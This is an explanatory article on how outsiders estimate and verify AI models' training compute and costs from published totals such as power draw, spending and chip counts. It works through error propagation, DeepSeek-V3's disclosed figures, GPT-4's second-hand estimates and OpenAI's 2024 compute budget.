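# Verifying undisclosed AI capabilities from published aggregate figures

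## What published totals are and how inferences from them work

Published aggregate figures are totals or summary numbers, such as power, spending, chips or a count of models, that do not describe the individual systems behind them. For example, an AI company might announce that its data centre draws one gigawatt of electricity and that it is training twenty models there. The leading developers release many such figures but few details of how they build any one model, so outsiders who want to know what the models can do have to reason from the totals.

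OpenAI's chief financial officer published a typical total in January 2026. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, but did not say which chips drew that power or how many were used for any given model.

Regulators have a stake in such inferences because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and regulators want to know how many models a rule will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that between 103 and 306 released models will exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Governments want to know what a rival state has built, and might look for estimates like one in *AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI largely from public evidence. It estimates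 that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Investors weighing the share sale of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could see a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 but no split between training and research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Forecasters extend all these totals into the future.

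### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. Its parameters, a very large set of numbers, determine how it processes them. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model, compare its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjust the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Running the finished model for a user, which the industry calls inference, does not change the parameters. The same chips can often do both jobs, which is one reason readers can conclude so little from a chip count.

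Engineers count arithmetic in floating point operations, or FLOP. A single addition or multiplication is one FLOP. Training compute is the FLOP used in the training run that produced one model. Total compute is all the computing a company has or uses for experiments, training and serving users. People often confuse the two, which causes much of the trouble with published totals.

Some models use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks, called experts. Its total parameters are all the learned numbers it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for any one token. The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active experts when it calculates training compute. A developer could therefore store far more parameters without using much more compute. Anyone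 can download an open-weight model and count its parameters, but outsiders can't do this with a closed model, which they can use only through a service or not at all.

### From a gigawatt to a capability

The inference has six steps: from power or spending to chips, from chips to total compute, from total compute to one training run, from that run to a model, from the model to its measured capability, and from measured to deployed capability.

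Converting a facility's power into a chip count is mostly engineering. Some of the electricity runs the cooling rather than the computers, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the facility's power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others, to find what the computing equipment uses. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding servers and network, gives the number of chips. For Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a common unit, that power is about 1,450 watts, of which the chip itself uses 700. A one-gigawatt site could therefore run about half a million H100s.

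That assumes the gigawatt figure is a capacity. If the company meant average draw, the site's capacity is larger, since Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. Computing power also depends on the type of chip, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, but 1.9 gigawatts would have run only about a million actual H100s. Growth rates also differ between the two measures. Friar's gigawatt figures rose 9.5-fold in two years, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the rise in OpenAI's computing power at about 17-fold.

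Spending offers a second way to estimate the number of chips. Media reports put OpenAI's 2025 cloud computing bill at $16 billion. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 900,000 chips for a year. This figure is plausible because it falls between Epoch AI's estimates of 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the time they run, and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed achieved in real work. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic and at half that in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI.

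The link from total compute to a single training run is much weaker. A company divides its chips among paying customers, experiments, failed runs and the run that produces a named model. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs' share of that spending was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for the smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If a company spends half its compute on research and development, and between a tenth and a quarter of that half on final runs, then all its final runs in a year come to between 5% and 12.5% of the total. This is a share of spending rather than FLOP, and the two may differ because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments tend to leave chips idle more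 often than final runs do.

Even if an analyst knew the training compute of one run, that figure would not determine the model's size. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens, so the same figure fits a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot. In a mixture-of-experts model, it barely constrains the total number of parameters.

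Testers measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Within one family of models, compute predicts scores reasonably well. It predicts them less well across families that differ in design and data, though Epoch AI finds that the two are still correlated. The prediction can also fail for an individual model. GPT-5, for example, took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores instead. It tells users to exclude those estimates from any study of how compute relates to scores, since including them would make the study circular.

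Deployed capability is what a system in use, inside or outside the company, can do with its tools, settings and running budget. A benchmark score describes a model together with its harness, the software that manages the model's context, tools and attempts. The same parameters may get more done with a different harness, or with ten attempts where the test allowed one. A company can also keep its most capable configuration for its own staff. A chip total gives only a loose idea of the running budget. In Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

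### How errors combine

Analysts state the uncertainty of such estimates as an error factor. "Within 3x" means between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. The factor usually describes a 90% interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. Epoch AI grades the entries in its model database as "confident" if they are within 3x, "likely" if within 10x and "speculative" if within 31x.

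Take three links, each with a 90% interval of 3x either way. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake about the number of chips makes no difference to a mistake about the share that went to training, some of the errors will usually cancel. The rule is to take the logarithm of each factor, square it, add up the squares, take the square root and convert back:

combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²))

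For three factors of 3, this gives 3^√3, or about 6.7x. The rule assumes that each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with overestimates as likely as underestimates by the same factor.

If all three links err in the same direction, each by its full 3x, the errors multiply and the result is off by 27x. This is very unlikely if the errors are independent. An estimate should overshoot its 90% interval about one time in twenty, so three independent estimates should all overshoot together about once in 8,000. But the errors may not be independent. Analysts often use a single guess, such as for utilisation or the price of a chip-hour, in several places, and a wrong guess then pushes every result the same way. To allow for this, Denain and Wu pick one utilisation and one price in each of their simulation's 50,000 draws and apply them to all models, reasoning that both depend mostly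 on the market or the period. If they had picked separate values for each model, the errors would have averaged out and the final interval would have looked narrower than the evidence justifies.

The rule also shows where better evidence would help most. Three independent links with factors of 1.4, 3 and 10 combine to about 13x. Making the 1.4x link perfect only lowers the combined factor to 12.8x. Outside estimates of electrical power, where the chain starts, are already accurate to about 1.4x. Epoch AI believes that 80% of its estimates of the wattage of a site's computing equipment are within that factor of the truth. Sharper satellite pictures of a data centre will therefore barely improve an estimate of one model inside it, as long as nobody outside knows what share of the chips that model got.

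None of this covers misidentification. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

### One total, many structures

If the one-gigawatt company's half a million H100s did nothing but train models for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That total could be a single run, twenty runs of 1.5 × 10²⁶ each, or a thousand of 3 × 10²⁴. Under a rule that applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, the company would have one model to report in the first case, twenty in the second, and none in the third. This is why Epoch AI has to treat the distribution of compute across models as a separate uncertain input when it projects how many models will pass such a threshold.

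The company's statement that it is training twenty models establishes only the average compute per model, and only if the chips do nothing else. One of the twenty could still be using nine tenths of the compute.

A total can still give an upper bound. At 100% utilisation, which no real run achieves, those chips would perform 7.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP of 8-bit arithmetic in 90 days. If the company claimed a run of 10²⁸ FLOP at that site in that time, an analyst could tell the claim was false without knowing anything about the model. An analyst who knows the site's power but not its chips has to assume the most efficient chips available, which gives a higher upper bound.

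The ceiling limits a company's computation, not the ability of its models. A company that finds a better training method can get more ability from the same FLOP, and one that starts from someone else's open-weight model benefits from training that its own total doesn't include. The ceiling also fails if the total leaves something out. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but it had also begun to rent from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the number of chips it owned was not a firm limit on the number it could use.

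### Estimating a figure and verifying it

Everything so far has been estimation, which means working out a likely value from evidence. Verification means testing a stated value against evidence that the person who stated it does not control. Suppose a café owner reports takings of £300,000 for the year. A neighbour could estimate the takings by counting customers through the window and multiplying by the price of a coffee. A tax inspector could verify the reported figure by comparing the owner's ledger with the card company's records.

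The inspector has to establish whether the owner's declarations are true (correctness) and whether they include everything they should (completeness). If the café has a second till whose sales never reach the ledger, the inspector can match every entry to a payment and still miss half the takings. Checking the entries more carefully will not reveal the second till, but other evidence might, such as how much milk the café buys. Arms control inspectors face the same difficulty with warheads and plutonium.

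Outsiders can do a fair amount to check whether figures for AI data centres are correct. Epoch AI compared six sources on the power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, some of them direct reports of capacity and others estimates from chips or cooling equipment. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Comparing several measurements of one quantity reduces uncertainty, whereas each extra step in a chain of inference adds to it. Checking whether the figures are complete is harder. Epoch AI estimates that its database of sites covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. More than half of the world's capacity could therefore be missing even if every entry is accurate.

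Company accounts raise the same two questions. Anthropic's prospectus is a declaration, a formal statement of holdings or activities that another party may check. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The first public version of the prospectus named a series of large computing deals, mentioned others without describing them, and left the total blank. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion. Anthropic later filled in the total as about $895.4 billion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported. The two sums may not cover the same things, since Tom's Hardware mixed firm minimums with caps and its own estimates, and Anthropic may have signed more deals in between. But a shortfall of roughly $90–115 billion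 is about what one would expect from carefully adding up an incomplete list.

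## DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4: training compute with and without disclosed inputs

How accurately an outsider can estimate a model's training compute depends mostly on what the developer has published. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, published almost everything needed to estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, its leading model of December 2024. OpenAI published none of the inputs for GPT-4, released in March 2023, so analysts have had to rely on second-hand reports. Analysts use the same arithmetic for both models, but they can check the result against the developer's figures only for DeepSeek-V3.

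### Two ways to calculate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods, both of which OpenAI had used earlier in an analysis called *AI and Compute*. One is to count the operations. For a language model this comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP used in training per active parameter per token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP, because at every layer the computer calculates how much the parameters contributed to the error and also how much the layer's inputs did, which it needs to continue to the previous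 layer. If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, its tokens count twice.

The other method applies the sum for a company's total compute to the chips and time of a single run, and requires no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI illustrates how to estimate compute from hardware and training time with ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates pictures. OpenAI had disclosed that one version took roughly 2,500 days of work by a V100, an older Nvidia chip, but not which number format the chips used. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a large company trained the model in 2020. Using the V100's peak speed for that format and an assumed utilisation of 30%, it estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50%, the top of the usual range for large runs, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²². Because this method requires such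 guesses, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the parameters and tokens.

### DeepSeek's figures against each other

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened in some respects to comply with American export rules.

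Counting the operations gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chip-hours equal about 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to complete 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H800 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so utilisation was about 35%, within the usual 30–50% range.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, where the chip's peak is twice as high as in 16-bit. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17%. If DeepSeek had published the chip-hours and nothing about the model, an analyst who took the 16-bit peak and guessed 40% utilisation would have estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 15% above the counted figure. An analyst who knew that the run used 8-bit arithmetic, and applied the same 40% to the 8-bit peak, would have made a worse estimate of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice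 the counted figure.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), published by DeepSeek's engineers five months later, reports a measured training speed of 3.85 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, about 12% above the 3.4 × 10¹⁴ that the formula implies. The difference comes from attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it, because the formula doesn't count the arithmetic for those comparisons. The paper puts V3's total compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, whereas six times the active parameters is 222 billion. At 250 billion FLOP per token, the run comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.86 × 10¹⁴ per second per chip, almost exactly the reported speed.

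Their figures allow a rough check on the size of that correction. They include a second speed, 4.32 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which counts every possible pair of tokens, including the half where a token would be compared with later ones. Using this speed instead of the first adds about 30 billion FLOP per token. The half that the model needs is the same size, so it should also take about 30 billion. Subtracting that from 250 billion leaves 220 billion, compared with the formula's 222 billion.

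The reported training time is also consistent with the cluster's throughput. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.667 million chip-hours, which is close to the 2.664 million DeepSeek had reported.

### What the agreement is worth

The figures fit very well, but DeepSeek supplied most of them. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, and the speed of an H800 can be checked without relying on DeepSeek. Only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used and how long its chips ran, and the calculations above mostly test the ratio between those two. If the real run had taken 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.3 million chip-hours, DeepSeek could have halved both numbers and the figures would have matched just as well.

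DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. Multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000 chip-hours, the reported total, so DeepSeek probably calculated the total this way. If so, the token and hour figures agree because one was derived from the other, not because they were measured separately.

The check would still catch some false claims. Even at the full 8-bit peak, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 460,000 H800-hours, so a claim to have trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 300,000 H800-hours could not have been true. A claim of 1.5 million would have been harder to dismiss, because it implies a speed of about 61% of the 16-bit peak, which is unusually high but might be achievable with 8-bit training.

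This evidence can help show whether the declared figures are correct, but not whether they are complete. DeepSeek states that it never had to roll the run back to an earlier point, and if that is true, the final run wasted little. But an abandoned first attempt at V3 on the same chips would not show up in the tokens or hours of the successful run. An analyst would need evidence from outside the run to find it, such as the cluster's operating logs or electricity bills.

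### The $5.6 million

DeepSeek's best-known total is V3's estimated training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek started with the pre-training hours and added 119,000 GPU hours for teaching V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. It then multiplied the sum, 2.788 million GPU hours, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

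*Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares "$5–6M" for DeepSeek with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and calls DeepSeek cost-efficient. It also attributes the 2.788 million GPU hours to a revised V3 that DeepSeek released in March 2025 after further training. DeepSeek had published that figure three months earlier, so it can't include the further training.

DeepSeek itself had warned that the price covers only the official training run and leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In ablation experiments, developers change or remove one component to see what difference it makes. These experiments can be large. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3.

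DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, or about two and a half hours of the cluster's time. In that stage, DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series, which reasons at length before answering, to teach V3 to reason. That model had to be trained first, and 5,000 GPU hours seem too few to include its training. So V3's final run took little compute partly because DeepSeek had already used compute elsewhere to develop some of V3's ability.

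Much of the disagreement about DeepSeek's $5.6 million comes from different meanings of "cost". *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, counting energy and the value the chips lost while in use. It puts the hardware cost of the model's whole development, including experiments, at $90 million, and the cost of buying the hardware outright at $800 million. GPT-4 therefore cost between 7 and 143 times as much as DeepSeek's $5.6 million, depending on the figure used. The $40 million is the most comparable because it covers only the final run. But DeepSeek used a rental price, and Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average, so the like-for-like ratio is probably nearer 14.

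The comparison with GPT-4o has the same weakness. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At DeepSeek's cost per FLOP for V3's pre-training, that much compute would cost $16–81 million. Either OpenAI paid more per FLOP or the $100 million figure covers more than a final run, in which case the two figures measure different things.

DeepSeek's figure can be put on other footings as well, though only roughly:

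| What the cost would include | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The final run at other rents | $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range in Epoch AI's study of OpenAI | $4.2–8.4 million |
| The final run and the experiments behind it | 1.2 to 4 times the final run, from Cottier and colleagues | $6.7–22 million |
| All research computing, if DeepSeek divides it as Z.ai and MiniMax do | Final runs at 12.3–22.6% of the total, from Denain and Wu | $25–45 million |
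| The 2,048 chips at manufacturing cost | $8,665 for each H100 with its share of server and network, from Cottier and colleagues | $18 million |

The rent makes little difference, but the allowance for experiments makes a good deal more, and the two sources for it disagree. Cottier and colleagues based theirs on older models such as GPT-3, while the shares for Z.ai and MiniMax cover all of those companies' spending on research computing, some of which went towards other models. The manufacturing cost is a minimum because it excludes Nvidia's profit. None of the rows includes salaries, which, with staff equity counted, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

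The $5.6 million is therefore a credible figure for renting the GPUs for one successful training run, which is all it was meant to cover. It's a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to catch up with DeepSeek.

V3's training figures are also a poor guide to the size of DeepSeek's chip fleet. The run shows that the company had at least 2,048 H800s, but it sets no maximum. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have linked 16,384 chips and that they deployed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". That number covers only one network. DeepSeek also needed chips for its experiments and for serving users, and V3's training figures would be the same whether it had a thousand more or fifty thousand more. An estimate of the fleet therefore has to start from other evidence, such as chip sales or the size of the company's data centres.

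### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek still publishes the inputs needed to count training operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 13 billion out of 284 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Pro, about three times the figure for V3, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash. An analyst who mistakenly used total parameters would get 3.2 × 10²⁶ for Pro, about 33 times too much.

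DeepSeek published V3's training chip-hours in the abstract of its report and the cost in the introduction. The V4 report gives neither figure in its abstract, its introduction or its account of pre-training the two models. Without chip-hours, nobody can repeat the check that worked so well for V3. Converting V4-Pro's counted FLOP at V3's efficiency gives about 7.9 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour, but these figures only restate the FLOP count in other units and aren't a second source of evidence.

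The formula also covers less of the work than it used to. DeepSeek trained V4 on passages of up to a million tokens, and the attention computation that the formula leaves out grows with passage length, although V4's design limits this growth. Post-training is also more elaborate. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. An analyst could safely ignore post-training for V3, where it took 0.2% of the chip-hours, but would be guessing that it is also negligible for V4.

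### GPT-4

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's parameters, tokens, chips or training time. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times that of DeepSeek-V3. It used the hardware method, with rough estimates of the chips and training time based on second-hand reporting.

Patel and Wong (2023) published one of the second-hand accounts, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, four months after GPT-4's release, using information they said they had gathered "from many sources". By their account, GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, is a mixture-of-experts model and runs on A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. They argued for the mixture-of-experts design from GPT-4's speed and price. If a model that size used every parameter for every token, a server would have to read them all from memory each time,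 and even eight H100s couldn't do that fast enough to keep up with a quick reader. OpenAI reached that speed with older chips and charged only $0.06 per thousand tokens. Outsiders could observe the speed and price, but they had to take the parameter count and training details on trust.

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts GPT-4's training at 90 to 100 days. To perform Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days, a cluster must average 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. That is equivalent to about 8,200 A100s at full speed, or 16,000 to 27,000 at the usual utilisation. Rumours have put the number of chips anywhere from 10,000 to 25,000. At 40% utilisation over 95 days, 10,000 A100s would perform 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 25,000 would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵.

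The training time is uncertain by about 5% either way, utilisation by 1.3x and the number of chips by 1.6x. If these ranges are about right and the three errors are independent, the estimate should be fairly good, with a combined error factor of about 1.7x. Epoch AI's own grades allow for much larger errors.

| Grade | Error factor at 90% | When Epoch AI gives it | What it would mean for GPT-4 (FLOP) |
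|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | The developer reported the inputs, or only utilisation needs a guess | 7.0 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10x | A further detail is ambiguous, such as the number format | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31x | The estimate rests on credible ranges for unreported hardware and time | 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, the range for GPT-4's training compute has a top of 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a thousand times the bottom, and neither end is believable. To reach the top in 95 days, OpenAI would have needed about half a million A100s, even at 50% utilisation. The top also exceeds the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, which xAI released two years later. Training at the bottom of the range would have taken fewer than a thousand chips and about a fifth of the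 compute used for DeepSeek-V3.

Epoch AI probably doesn't mean its grade so literally. The grade describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so it can imply a wider error range than the compute estimate warrants. Epoch AI also grades GPT-4 inconsistently. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP labels the same estimate "low-precision", which it treats as better than "speculative". If "low-precision" corresponds to the middle grade, the error factor is 10x.

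The gap between 1.7x and 31x comes mostly from doubt about the second-hand reports. If the sources knew how many chips OpenAI used, the compute estimate is nearly as reliable as the one for ImageGPT, but if they were repeating a rumour, estimating utilisation carefully won't make it reliable. It seems reasonable to treat the GPT-4 figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP as accurate to within a factor of two or three, with some chance that it's simply wrong.

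Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute matters if a rule sets a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. Assuming lognormal errors, the chance that GPT-4 took less than that is about 13% with an error factor of 3x and 36% with a factor of 31x. To judge whether GPT-4 crossed the threshold, an analyst first has to decide how far to trust anonymous sources.

One partial cross-check comes from Inflection, an American developer, which stated that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ for its earlier and weaker model, Inflection-2. Epoch AI thought it unlikely that the better model had used less, so it raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 1.0 × 10²⁵ and didn't change its figure for GPT-4. Keeping the 40% ratio instead would raise the GPT-4 figure to at least 2.5 × 10²⁵,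 which is only about 20% higher. This is encouraging if Inflection knew something about GPT-4 that analysts didn't, but it may have been working from the same rumours.

Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million for GPT-4's final run can't serve as a second cross-check, because they based their cost estimates on Epoch AI's database of models. If the reports behind GPT-4's entry are wrong, the cost estimate is probably wrong too.

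### Closed models after GPT-4

Analysts have less information about most of the closed models that followed. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It called nine of the estimates "high-precision", mostly because the developer had published parameter and token counts, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, or had talked openly about its hardware, as xAI did for Grok 3. It gave no estimate for eight models, four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and the video generator Sora) and four from Google (Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of the video generator Veo). Epoch AI included these eight because they performed well and their developers had plenty of chips. It named another 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ FLOP but couldn't rule out.

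Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate its training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A vague remark about cost from an informed source can therefore narrow an estimate to about 3x either way, the width of Epoch AI's best grade.

There is no such remark for Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute it had inferred from benchmark scores. It supposed that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of that model, and that Opus 4, being larger, must have used even more compute. It estimated a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4 and entered 1.5 × 10²⁶, marked speculative. If the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too high, the others probably are too.

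Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models such as o1 and o3. Estimates inferred from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute was public, but Epoch AI won't use this method for models that raise their scores by doing extra computing while they answer. Readers can also easily mistake a figure for the final training run for the total compute used in development. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 based on final runs alone, and thought that the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

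Epoch AI uses different estimates of GPT-4o's training compute for different purposes. Its list gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated from benchmark scores. Its study of OpenAI's spending uses a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is meant to contain the true value with 80% probability and has a midpoint of 2.2 × 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale. The two estimates are compatible, but anyone who cites only the first is using a number near the top of the range.

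## OpenAI's compute spending in 2024: from a company total to single training runs

The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 each started from one training run. An analyst can also start from a company's total compute spending for a year and estimate how much went to the runs that produced its models. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's 2024 spending and concluded that final training runs took about a tenth of the research and development compute budget.

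### The investor documents

OpenAI shared the underlying figures with investors in September 2024. Journalists saw the documents, and The Information and The New York Times reported spending for the year of $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. These figures were partly projections, since a quarter of the year remained.

The $1 billion for research compute is only part of what OpenAI spent on it in 2024, because OpenAI amortised the cost, spreading it over several years and counting one year's portion. The reports gave the period only as "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two, which makes the full bill $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion for research and development, and adding inference gives $6.8 billion for all of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024, so its rental bills should cover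 nearly all the compute it used.

The total is fairly sensitive to the assumed schedule. It would be $5.8 billion if OpenAI had not spread the cost at all, $7.8 billion with a three-year schedule, and $9.8 billion with a five-year schedule. The two-year assumption could also make the total too high, because the $1 billion counted in 2024 may include part of the 2023 bill. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on research compute in 2023 and spread that over two years as well, $250 million of the $1 billion would come from the 2023 bill, and the 2024 bill would be $1.5 billion.

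Epoch AI combined research and training spending because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguished the two. It also checked whether the total was plausible. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 and reportedly lost a lot of money, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion, and compute was probably its largest cost. These figures make a total of around $6 billion believable, but Epoch AI couldn't use them to tell $5.8 billion from $6.8 billion.

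### GPT-4.5's final run

The most expensive run was probably GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the number of chips and the training time than about the FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying chips, hours and the price per chip-hour, which didn't require guessing the utilisation.

| Input | Low | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
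| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate |
| Days | 90 | 165 | Training probably began in May and ended in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 | A typical market rent of about $2 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $1.19 billion | The three inputs multiplied together |

The low and high inputs are 10th and 90th percentiles, so each input's range should have an 80% chance of containing the true value. The cost range is much more likely to contain the true cost. For the run to cost as little as $130 million, the inputs would have to be low together, but a small cluster may well go with a long run or a high price.

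The rule for combining independent errors gives a middle value of about $390 million for the cost, with a 90% interval from about $170 million to $900 million, or a factor of 2.3 either way. The full range, from $130 million to $1.19 billion, is a factor of about 3 either way and should contain the true cost about 97% of the time.

The inputs may not be independent. If OpenAI planned a fixed amount of training, a larger cluster would have finished sooner, and the interval should be even narrower. A more serious worry is that satellite images show how many chips a site could hold, but not what the chips were doing. If OpenAI used a third of the Goodyear chips for other work, an estimate based on the whole site would be 50% too high, and none of the three ranges was designed to cover that error.

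### Final runs and everything else

For the other models, Epoch AI guessed a range of FLOP and converted it into dollars. At 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s costs about $14 million. GPT-4o's range of 10²⁵ to 5×10²⁵ FLOP therefore comes to $14–70 million, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP comes to $1.4–14 million. The range for Sora Turbo, a video generator, is 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or $1.4–140 million, which mostly reflects how little is known about its training compute. For reasoning models such as o1, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base model, which it presumed to be GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. For later updates of GPT-4o, such as its image generator, it assumed between 1% and 100% of GPT-4o's compute.

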